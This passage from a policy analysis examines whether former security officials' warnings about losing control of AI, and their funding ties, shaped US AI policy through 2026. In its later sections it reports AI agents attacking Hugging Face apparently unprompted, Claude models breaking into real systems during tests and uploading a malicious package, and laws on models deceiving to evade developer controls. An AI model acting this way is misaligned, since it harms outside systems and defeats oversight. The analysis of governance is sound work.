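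Both accounts can be true. RAND's job is to advise governments, and in this case its advice came from people who shared the views of a major funder. The VentureBeat reporter had just learned from her own work why this matters. She had published an article about the theft of AI models that drew on an Anthropic executive and two RAND researchers, and had treated the company and the think tank as separate sources. Politico's article, published the next day, led her to discover that Matheny also sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

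Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the reporting to accuse RAND of taking part in a plan to control speech. In his letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he pointed out that the order contained all six policy recommendations from a RAND official's Senate testimony the previous month. He demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order.

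The letter makes some fair points about money and influence but is careless elsewhere. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of the AI companies, although Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds it. It also lists Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee, nine months after his term was due to end.

### Commercial interests

Money from companies can be as hard to trace as money from foundations. Carson's group takes no company money, but he also helps lead Public First Action, which had more than $50 million on hand in April 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First Action's only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

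Anthropic has commercial reasons to support regulation. Stricter rules might cost it less than they would cost competitors that have spent less on safety, and a reputation for caution could help it win customers. But Anthropic would also have to obey the rules. Carson has asked for audits and reporting duties that would apply to Anthropic's own tests, so the company has not bought a spokesman who would exempt it from oversight.

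The rest of the money is harder to judge, because Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes the group for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs while keeping the original donors anonymous. The criticism is deserved, because the group asks AI companies to be more transparent.

Several messengers have also earned a living from the subject. Jeremie Harris called Gladstone a "neutral source of expert technical analysis," but a firm that trains and briefs officials benefits when they see AI as urgent. Beall ran Amazon's cloud program for the defense industry before he became an advocate. Tarun Chhabra testified about Chinese AI while working for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. These interests favor different messages. A consultant benefits from any kind of alarm about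 AI, while an AI company benefits more from fear of China than from fear that its own product will escape human control.

### Do the credentials front for a movement?

David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, gave the most hostile account of these ties. He said Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. Fortune reported that he cited as evidence polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in their censorship, economies and experience with technology companies, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of what the grants did. Sacks also had interests of his own as a venture capitalist with close ties to Silicon Valley.

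A more careful version of his argument would be that the movement knew its own advocates had little credibility in Washington, so it paid people with security credentials to repeat its message. The opposing explanation is that funders looked for people who already shared their concern and helped them do more. Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. That would be a reason to expect many connections even without a plan.

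Knowing what each messenger believed before receiving any money would help in judging their independence. Matheny worked on existential risk years before Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, so Open Philanthropy clearly did not buy his opinion. But his case is also poor evidence that security work leads people to worry about AI, since he was worried before he did that work. The Harris brothers say GPT-3 convinced them in 2020, before they had founded Gladstone or won a federal contract. Their account is plausible, though self-reported.

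It is harder to tell how independent Beall and Carson are. Beall was warning officials about AI at Gladstone before he joined the AI Policy Network, so the network's donors did not give him the idea. A memo or speech from his Pentagon years about AI escaping human control would show that he was concerned before he met the Harrises, but none seems to be public. Carson founded his group before the 2024 grant that Impala lists, but he could have expected foundation support when he started. It is unclear when he first became concerned about losing control of AI.

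Another test of independence is whether a group publishes findings its funders would dislike. In 2025, RAND released its study of extinction in the same month as Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million gift. The study found that AI would have great difficulty killing everyone. The security survey's low estimates of extinction also suggest independence, since a group that existed only to promote its funders' views would have little reason to publish either result. Stronger evidence would come from a messenger who kept giving the same warning after losing a grant, or who changed position soon after receiving one.

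Defenders of the messengers can also say that who funds an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of who funds Carson, and any flaw in the power-seeking theorem would be a flaw whether or not Gladstone had any contact with effective altruists. This is a good answer for anyone able to check the argument. A busy member of Congress usually can't, and relies partly on the witness's judgment, so the witness's independence still matters.

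The evidence fits the second explanation better, but funding can distort a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten of a hundred former officials fear losing control of AI, ten think the fear is foolish, and the rest have no strong view. If foundations give the first ten salaries, staff and introductions to Congress, and nobody does the same for the second ten, lawmakers will hear mostly from the first group. Even if every witness is sincere, lawmakers will overestimate how many former officials share the fear. Companies that want lighter rules can do the same for former officials who want to move faster, and these companies have far more money than the foundations.

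## Does a security background make a warning more persuasive?

A security background could help someone warning about AI get a meeting, convince the people in it, or win a vote. Research on lobbying suggests that government experience helps people get meetings, partly through the contacts that come with it. Experiments with military messengers have found smaller and less consistent effects on people's beliefs. Military leaders have changed public support for policies on war, but not on climate change. Most of this evidence concerns subjects other than AI and audiences other than Congress.

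### Contacts and expertise

The clearest evidence on access comes from lobbyists who used to work for a senator. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that these lobbyists' revenue fell immediately by 24 percent when the senator left office, and that the drop lasted. The lobbyists' knowledge of government hadn't changed, so clients had probably been paying for access to the senator.

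Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, compared the value of lobbyists' contacts and expertise, using federal filings from 1999 to 2008 that name about 37,000 lobbyists. They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians they gave campaign money to, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Clients of outside lobbying firms paid 8 to 10 percent more when the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, or about $5,000 to $6,300 on an average filing of $63,200. They paid 3 to 5 percent more when the team included a specialist in the issue.

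When the researchers estimated what each lobbyist added individually, specialists earned no premium. People who had worked in the White House earned 12 to 15 percent more, even after the researchers accounted for their connections. White House experience is the closest these data have to a security background, since Bertrand and colleagues did not look at Pentagon experience separately. The premium could reflect knowledge of how the executive branch works, or contacts that campaign donations do not measure.

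For the AI messengers, this suggests that a Pentagon career is most useful for meeting people at the Pentagon. It helps less with getting meetings in Congress, where the AI Policy Network hired former congressional staff and a former congressman to lobby. Contacts also lose their value as people retire or lose elections. The Harris brothers briefed security officials for a year without having had security careers, so such a career is not required to get these meetings.

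Specialist lobbyists did have more connections across party lines, which matters for a cause seeking votes from both parties. Bertrand and colleagues found that about 17 percent of the nonspecialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 26 percent of the specialists. Politicians seem more willing to hear from the other side when the lobbyist knows the subject, though expertise in this study meant years of lobbying on one issue rather than a government career.

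These figures don't show what happened in the meetings. A client may pay for access that achieves nothing. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists the effect of lobbying on governments' policy choices as one of the main unresolved methodological problems.

### Generals on the use of force

Military messengers should be most persuasive about war. In *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) told some participants in a national survey what senior officers thought about proposed interventions abroad. According to CNAS (2013), which published the study, 5,500 adults took part in the summer of 2012. Military opposition lowered public support for using force by 7 percentage points and endorsement raised it by 3, with the largest effects among Republicans.

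The same researchers found the same imbalance in a larger series of experiments, with nearly 12,000 interviews. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) concludes that officers' views worked mainly by changing how legitimate a mission seemed, and less by changing whether people expected it to succeed. If that applies to AI, a retired general would mainly help by making loss of control a respectable thing to worry about. That would be useful to a movement whose opponents call it a cult of doomers, even if the general taught people nothing new about the risk.

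These effects are modest, even though the researchers describe the subject as "squarely within the zone of military expertise." Generals know a lot about what happens when complicated systems fail under pressure, but few have trained a neural network, and whether a trained model will resist shutdown is well outside their expertise.

### Military messengers on climate change

Climate change is a better comparison, because it is also a technical danger that most officers have not studied. In July 2018, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland recruited 1,850 people online and gave each of them one short appeal (*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, 2019). Half the appeals presented climate change as a threat to national security, through migration and conflict over water, and half as a threat to the environment. Each appeal cited climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic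 leaders, military leaders ("including generals and homeland security officers") or nobody in particular. The ten versions had about 185 readers each.

Readers were more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security when an appeal came from military leaders than when the same appeal had no named source. Among Republicans who read the security appeal, attributing it to military leaders raised the average rating from 2.09 to 2.56 on a five-point scale. But across the whole sample, military leaders did not make readers more likely to see climate change as an environmental threat. Attributing the security appeal to them also had no effect on whether readers thought the climate was changing. Readers apparently accepted military leaders as authorities on security but not on much else.

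A retired general may persuade people that AI is a national security issue, which few people in Washington now dispute, without persuading them that an AI system might escape its developers' control.

Some of the other results for Republicans may be due to chance. The researchers made 56 comparisons for that group and marked 14 as statistically significant. Their loosest standard was a one-tailed test at the 10 percent level, applied in both directions, so about 11 of the 56 would pass by chance if the messengers made no difference. The finding about military leaders and the security threat is more reliable because it appeared in the full sample with both appeals.

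Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021) reported a larger effect in *A call to arms for climate change*. In May 2019 they showed 1,702 American adults either an article on the history of baseball or one of four invented op-eds about climate change. Each op-ed was attributed to either a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or a soldier with ten years of service writing in *The Military Times*, and stressed either the environment or national security. Among the most conservative respondents, 38 percent of those who read the soldier's op-ed about national security said that humans were causing climate change, compared with 16 percent of those who read about baseball.

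That 22-point gain seems to be weaker evidence for military messengers once the soldier is compared with the scientist. Motta and colleagues highlight the comparison between the soldier's op-ed and the baseball op-ed, but their published coefficients can also be used to estimate the effects of the others. The table shows results for the most conservative respondents, with the three middle rows calculated from those coefficients.

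| What they read | Said humans cause climate change | Were highly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| History of baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on national security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 31% |

The soldier's op-ed changed beliefs about the cause of climate change no more than the scientist's did. Reading any op-ed about climate change made the largest difference, and the security argument may have added a little. The soldier may have raised concern slightly more than the scientist, but Motta and colleagues did not test the two authors against each other, and the gaps are small enough to be chance. The experiment is much better evidence that talking to conservatives about climate change works than that a soldier should be the one to do it.

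The two studies also had different results for scientists. When climate scientists made the security appeal in Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, readers became less likely to say that climate change was happening and less supportive of laws to address it. Bolsen and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment by Teresa Myers and others in which a security message with no matching messenger angered people who already doubted climate change. One explanation is that people resent hearing a military argument from someone without military standing. If so, an AI researcher who talks about beating China might do worse than a general saying the same thing. But the scientist in Motta's study made a security argument to conservatives and did about as well as the soldier, so the mismatch may not matter much.

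### From concern to a vote

Neither climate experiment found that military messengers increased support for climate policy. Motta and colleagues asked about power plant emissions, fuel efficiency, corporate tax incentives and an international agreement, and none of their op-eds changed conservatives' views on these. They suggest this may be because the op-eds did not propose any policy. That is reasonable but can't be the whole explanation, because Bolsen and colleagues' appeals did call for energy efficiency and renewable power, and attributing the security appeal to military leaders still did not increase support for laws promoting them.

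Party leaders did slightly better. When Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, Republican readers' support for those laws rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although this was one of the weaker results. A senator's party colleagues may therefore influence a vote more than a retired admiral does.

Legislators may also respond differently from the public because they have staff, hear from lobbyists every day, and have to defend their votes. Schiff and Schiff (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to state legislators and found that stories about its effects were as persuasive as expert information. This fits the 2025 House hearing, where two members directed their questions about AI models misbehaving in tests to Anthropic's witness rather than to Beall.

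### How much carries over to AI

The value of a military messenger probably depends on how partisan the subject is. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine survey experiments on subjects including climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. On some subjects, any expert could shift opinion, even one from the other side, while on others people responded only to messages from partisans. Guisinger and Saunders had expected this difference to depend on how polarized each subject was.

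Climate change was already very polarized when the two experiments took place, and AI is less so. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which includes a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines whether that will last. If AI stays bipartisan, a retired general might be persuasive, but so might a laboratory researcher. If it becomes as partisan as climate change, legislators may ignore both and follow their party. A security background would help most in between, when people have begun to distrust the usual experts but have not yet taken their party's side.

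Climate messengers also had a scientific consensus behind them, since nearly all climate scientists have concluded that humans are warming the planet. Researchers disagree about the chance of losing control of AI, so a committee that hears from a worried former official can easily find another who isn't worried. Participants in these experiments read one message, with no opposing argument, and answered questions immediately afterward. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that competing messages and forgetting would probably shrink the effects outside a survey.

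Two studies from 2026 suggest that what a message says can matter more than who says it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes focus groups in July and August in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

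This is weaker evidence than an experiment. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, it also changed other parts of the script, and it published no figures. It did not test a military messenger either. But a real incident gives people something to judge for themselves, which may reduce the need for a trusted messenger. Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Messengers may therefore not have to convince people about loss of control before winning support for some AI policies.

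The other study, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,601 Americans about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes, using messages with different labels. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that it made no difference whether the label credited an AI or a human expert. If people are equally persuaded by an expert and a machine, they may not care much which kind of expert is speaking. But people may rely on credentials more when they can't follow the argument, and the inner workings of an AI model are harder to judge without help than student athletes' pay.

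### A test on congressional staff

A randomized experiment on congressional staff could answer the question for AI. Each aide would read the same one-page warning about loss of control, signed by a retired military officer, a researcher at an AI company or a nonprofit advocate, chosen at random. To avoid deceiving anyone, the organizers could recruit a real signer of each kind who agreed with every word. Recruiting several of each kind would be better, because one famous general could otherwise skew the result.

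The organizers should measure the effects on access, belief and policy separately. For access, they could offer a briefing with the signer and count how many aides accept. For belief, they could ask aides how likely it is that people will lose control of an AI system within ten years. They should ask separately about misuse and China, because an aide could finish the page more worried about China, which is not what the page warns about. For policy, they could ask whether the aide would recommend a particular bill, such as one requiring companies to report incidents, and later check whether the member cosponsored it.

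Researchers have run similar experiments on politicians. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018), Zelizer randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that the work involved in-person briefings for about 75 legislators in a Southern state, with material prepared on 16 bills. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* describes an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament considered a crisis after receiving randomly varied information about public opinion.

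The main difficulty is that Congress is small. Aides in the same office talk to one another, so everyone in an office should see the same signature. If one aide from each of the 535 voting members' offices took part, each of the three signatures would reach about 178 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits aides roughly in half, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between two messengers. Military leaders moved public opinion on war by just 3 to 7 points. The experiment would probably miss an effect of that size, so a null result would not show that credentials are useless.

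Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and adding committee staff would each make the test more sensitive. The organizers could also run it on the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, who have been passing their own AI laws. That sample would be large enough to detect small effects, but state legislators deal with the Pentagon far less than Congress does, so a general might impress them more.

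## Did the warnings change policy?

By December 2026, the United States had partial versions of several measures Gladstone had asked for in 2024. Few of them were law, and it is hard to trace any of them to a former official's warning about loss of control. Much of the policy change came after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and after AI models broke into real computer systems that summer. The messengers' strongest claims to have shaped a policy response are RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, and a 2025 Senate bill that has not passed.

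| Gladstone's 2024 proposal | What exists in December 2026 | Is it law? | Public link to a security messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring body | A testing office in the Commerce Department, a classified test of models' hacking abilities, a White House task force | No, executive action only | The AI Policy Network lobbied to make the office permanent |
| Preparedness and warning system | A Pentagon committee on future AI; no government-wide warning system | Yes, for the committee | None known |
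| Safety research | A 2025 White House plan for research on AI control | No | The network lobbied for research money |
| Licensing agency | No agency; government review of some models before release | No; bills pending | None known for the review |
| Liability | Bills and proposals | No | The network lobbied on liability |
| Limits on open weights | No general federal limit | No | None known |
| Chip controls | Export licenses, extended in 2026 to some remote use | Yes, as regulations | Several former officials asked for tighter controls, mainly because of China |
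| International regime | No treaty or agency | No | Beall asked for a narrow dialogue with China |

The last column covers only public documents. A good briefing for a congressional aide would not appear in them, so "none known" is weak evidence that nobody asked.

### The parts that are law

In December 2025, Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than anything now in use, and for reducing its risks. It must also study how AI might develop into AGI, including in rival countries, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

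Gladstone wanted this sort of preparation, and few other federal laws deal with AGI. But the committee advises the Pentagon on its own use of AI and has no power over the companies that build the models. It is also unclear who asked for the committee. The AI Policy Network is a plausible supporter because it lobbied on the readiness of security agencies, but Beall's main request to Congress in 2025 was for a testing program.

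The Biden administration introduced chip controls in October 2022, sixteen months before Gladstone delivered its report. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Tarun Chhabra, a former official, had asked a Senate subcommittee for controls on remote access eleven months earlier. The rule clearly matches his request, though he made it to hold back China and was working for Anthropic at the time.

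Congress is still much more comfortable with that subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in the first week of December 2026 about the diversion of chips to China. Huang said he had not known about the diversion.

Some states have gone further than Congress on loss of control. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a safety incident in some circumstances. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left out this kind of incident. A Pentagon career presumably carries less weight with state lawmakers than it does in Washington, so the state laws are poor evidence of the veterans' influence.

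### How a voluntary review became something like licensing

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models." Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

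A year earlier, Beall had asked Congress for classified tests of both weaponization and loss of control. The NSA's test covers only weaponization, and only for cyberattacks. It can measure how well a model breaks into computers, but not whether the model would do so unasked. The order's section on crime has a similar gap. It directs the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face apparently without anyone telling them to.

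Anthropic's Mythos model probably did more than any former official to bring about the executive order. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, until Anthropic announced the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also links the order to the security flaws that models like Mythos were revealing.

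An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review each model. According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection was that this would slow American developers in the race with China. Trump canceled the release of that draft and signed the 30-day version twelve days later. Many former officials had spent years telling Washington how important that race was, and that argument probably helped weaken the safety review.

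The review soon stopped being voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models altogether and restored them on July 1. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the department's action to a concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a flaw that adversaries might use to get around the model's safeguards. Both grounds relate to misuse. By late June, OpenAI had apparently also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

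Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order alone. Just Security points out that he would have needed either an existing law that gave him the power or a new one from Congress. The department could get much the same result using existing export control law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) also describes it as de facto licensing.

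Advocates of licensing have little reason to celebrate, because the license Gladstone had in mind would have come from an agency created by Congress, under rules that companies could read in advance. The administration instead kept its framework secret after finishing it in early August, as De Mooy (2026) complained at the time in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Two months later, Conner still could not tell which models it covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic after a feud over military use of Claude. If so, the withdrawal is weak evidence that officials feared the technology.

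Greg Allen said in 2024 that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without an outside shock. Mythos was such a shock, but the administration only restricted who could use certain finished models.

### The 2025 Senate bill

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, three months after Beall testified to the House China committee. The bill would set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including classified tests, and to collect data on dangers such as loss of control and weaponization by adversaries. A developer that released an advanced system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

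The bill closely resembles Beall's request for a classified program to measure the same two risks. It is much stricter, however, because he had not proposed requiring companies to take part. The AI Policy Network lists the bill in its lobbying report for early 2026, but the senators had introduced it months before.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal did not get the idea of regulating powerful models from Gladstone or Beall. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency for such models to a subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. That September, five months before Gladstone delivered its report, the two senators published a framework that called for an independent body to license advanced AI. Beall may have influenced their choice of classified tests and their attention to loss of control, but he and the senators' staff could also have gotten both ideas from the same researchers.

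The two senators' AI bill did not become law. In September 2026, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan began with a nearly 300-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have given the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a permanent basis in law. The AI Policy Network had lobbied for that, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the text to a longstanding bipartisan bill. The Biden administration had announced the office under another name in November 2023.

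Brendan Steinhauser, Beall's former partner in the Americans for AI Safety super PAC, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, ArcaMax reported, but he opposed its override of state laws. His comments show that loss of control had become a normal subject for a bipartisan House bill by June, before most of the summer's incidents became public.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would have let the government suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains.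 Trahan later revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Two stronger proposals followed. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the closest of the three proposals to Gladstone's licensing agency. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

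The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who first released an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, even internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

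These provisions deal with loss of control more directly than anything else in federal policy. Internal tests might have caught the kind of behavior that OpenAI's agents showed, and the liability rule would cover an attack that nobody had ordered. In 2025, Beall told Nathaniel Moran that the red line was an AI that could build its successors, and the power over automated research addresses that danger. But most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law, and judging by 2026, several new generations of models could appear in that time.

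The bills differ on who should test the models, which hints at where their ideas came from. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organizations. Capitol Releases quotes the head of Fathom, a group that supported FRONTIER, calling for a "competitive market of independent verifiers." The Pentagon and Gladstone contributed little to that idea. SAFE AI would have the government do the testing. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had noted that, with only about five frontier companies to test, government assessments might be faster and more independent than private ones. The institute may have influenced the SAFE AI draft, but it left the choice between government and private testing to policymakers, and others could easily have made the same point.

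### The summer incidents and the September alarm

Several other events could explain why Congress took more interest in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's runaway agents were the most dramatic. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

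Then AI company employees began to speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and publicly warned of extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he considered current models low-risk. Neither man needed a security background to attract attention, because both had worked at one of the companies they were warning about.

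Coxon's resignation probably gets too much credit for what the Senate did next. On September 10, two days after the resignation, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. They had almost certainly begun working on it before Coxon resigned. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

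The warnings did not produce a law. By mid-September, John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had his own safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump still opposed regulation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

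The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That week a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, even though he is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

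At a Senate hearing on September 30, the day Daniel Kokotajlo testified, Hawley called for making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, so his authority came from the industry. He also led the work on *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Policy Network's legislative strategist co-wrote, so his testimony and the network's lobbying should not be treated as wholly separate causes.

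Ro Khanna heard Beall's warning in person at the 2025 hearing, but asked Beall about jobs. He later wrote to Chinese AI companies and to the Director of National Intelligence. Beall's testimony may have influenced those letters, though the incidents and warnings of 2026 are a more obvious explanation.

The November elections also gave Democrats good reason to publish ambitious proposals in the following weeks, whatever any witness had told them. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and the main sponsors of all three bills now under discussion include Democrats.

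### The White House accord

While the Senate talks were failing, the White House made its own agreement with the industry. On September 29, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

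According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed that each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

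Less than two weeks before the companies signed the accord, Brad Carson had asked for a law requiring independent auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered outside evaluators more access by then. The accord therefore includes a weaker version of an idea that he and the companies were discussing at the same time.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord, which shows that the administration is treating advanced AI as a security matter. But the accord's remedies come from corporate finance. Auditors, internal controls and board committees are everyday tools at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. These tools can work well when auditors know what to look for, but there is not yet an agreed way to audit a model for a tendency to escape.

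One of the safety task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who dismissed the public alarm as a "doom loop" in September. He may have changed his mind since then, but it is at least as likely that he doesn't share the fear and helps run the task force because the president wanted one and the companies had agreed to it.

### What the timing can show

Timing rules out some popular explanations. The summer's break-ins came after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025. Anthropic had not disclosed any of its four incidents when Trump signed his order or when House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Gladstone's report came after the chip controls of 2022 and after the Biden administration announced its testing office in 2023.

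Timing is much less helpful for judging the messengers as a group. They have been briefing officials since 2021, so their warnings came before almost every policy in the table, whether or not those warnings had any influence.

The federal government acted on AI before Mythos, but it moved much faster afterward. From 2021 to March 2026, the messengers had meetings, a State Department contract and a respectful hearing in the House. In that period, the government introduced the chip controls, set up the testing office and the Pentagon committee, and offered some grants concerned mainly with misuse. Biden's executive order of October 2023, to which RAND had contributed, required companies to report on their most powerful models until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, but it did not pass. In the eight months from April 2026, the administration issued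 a new executive order, restricted specific models and reached an accord with six companies, and members of Congress introduced three serious bills. The messengers were active in both periods, so their warnings alone cannot account for the change of pace.

The warnings could still have prepared people in government for the incidents. An aide who had already heard of loss of control might have understood the OpenAI incident sooner and known which remedies to suggest. The June draft in the House fits this idea, since it dealt with the subject before most of the incidents were public. But many academics, company researchers and advocates had been giving similar warnings. And if Bullock is right that the administration's officials were dismissing such concerns until April, five years of briefings had done little to prepare them.

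Moran's case shows how hard it is to separate these influences. He was the Republican who came closest to Beall's concern in 2025. According to Hashim and colleagues, he now argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Beall may have encouraged that view, but Moran had raised the problem of uncontrollable AI before Beall answered him, and his new argument is about winning the 2028 election.

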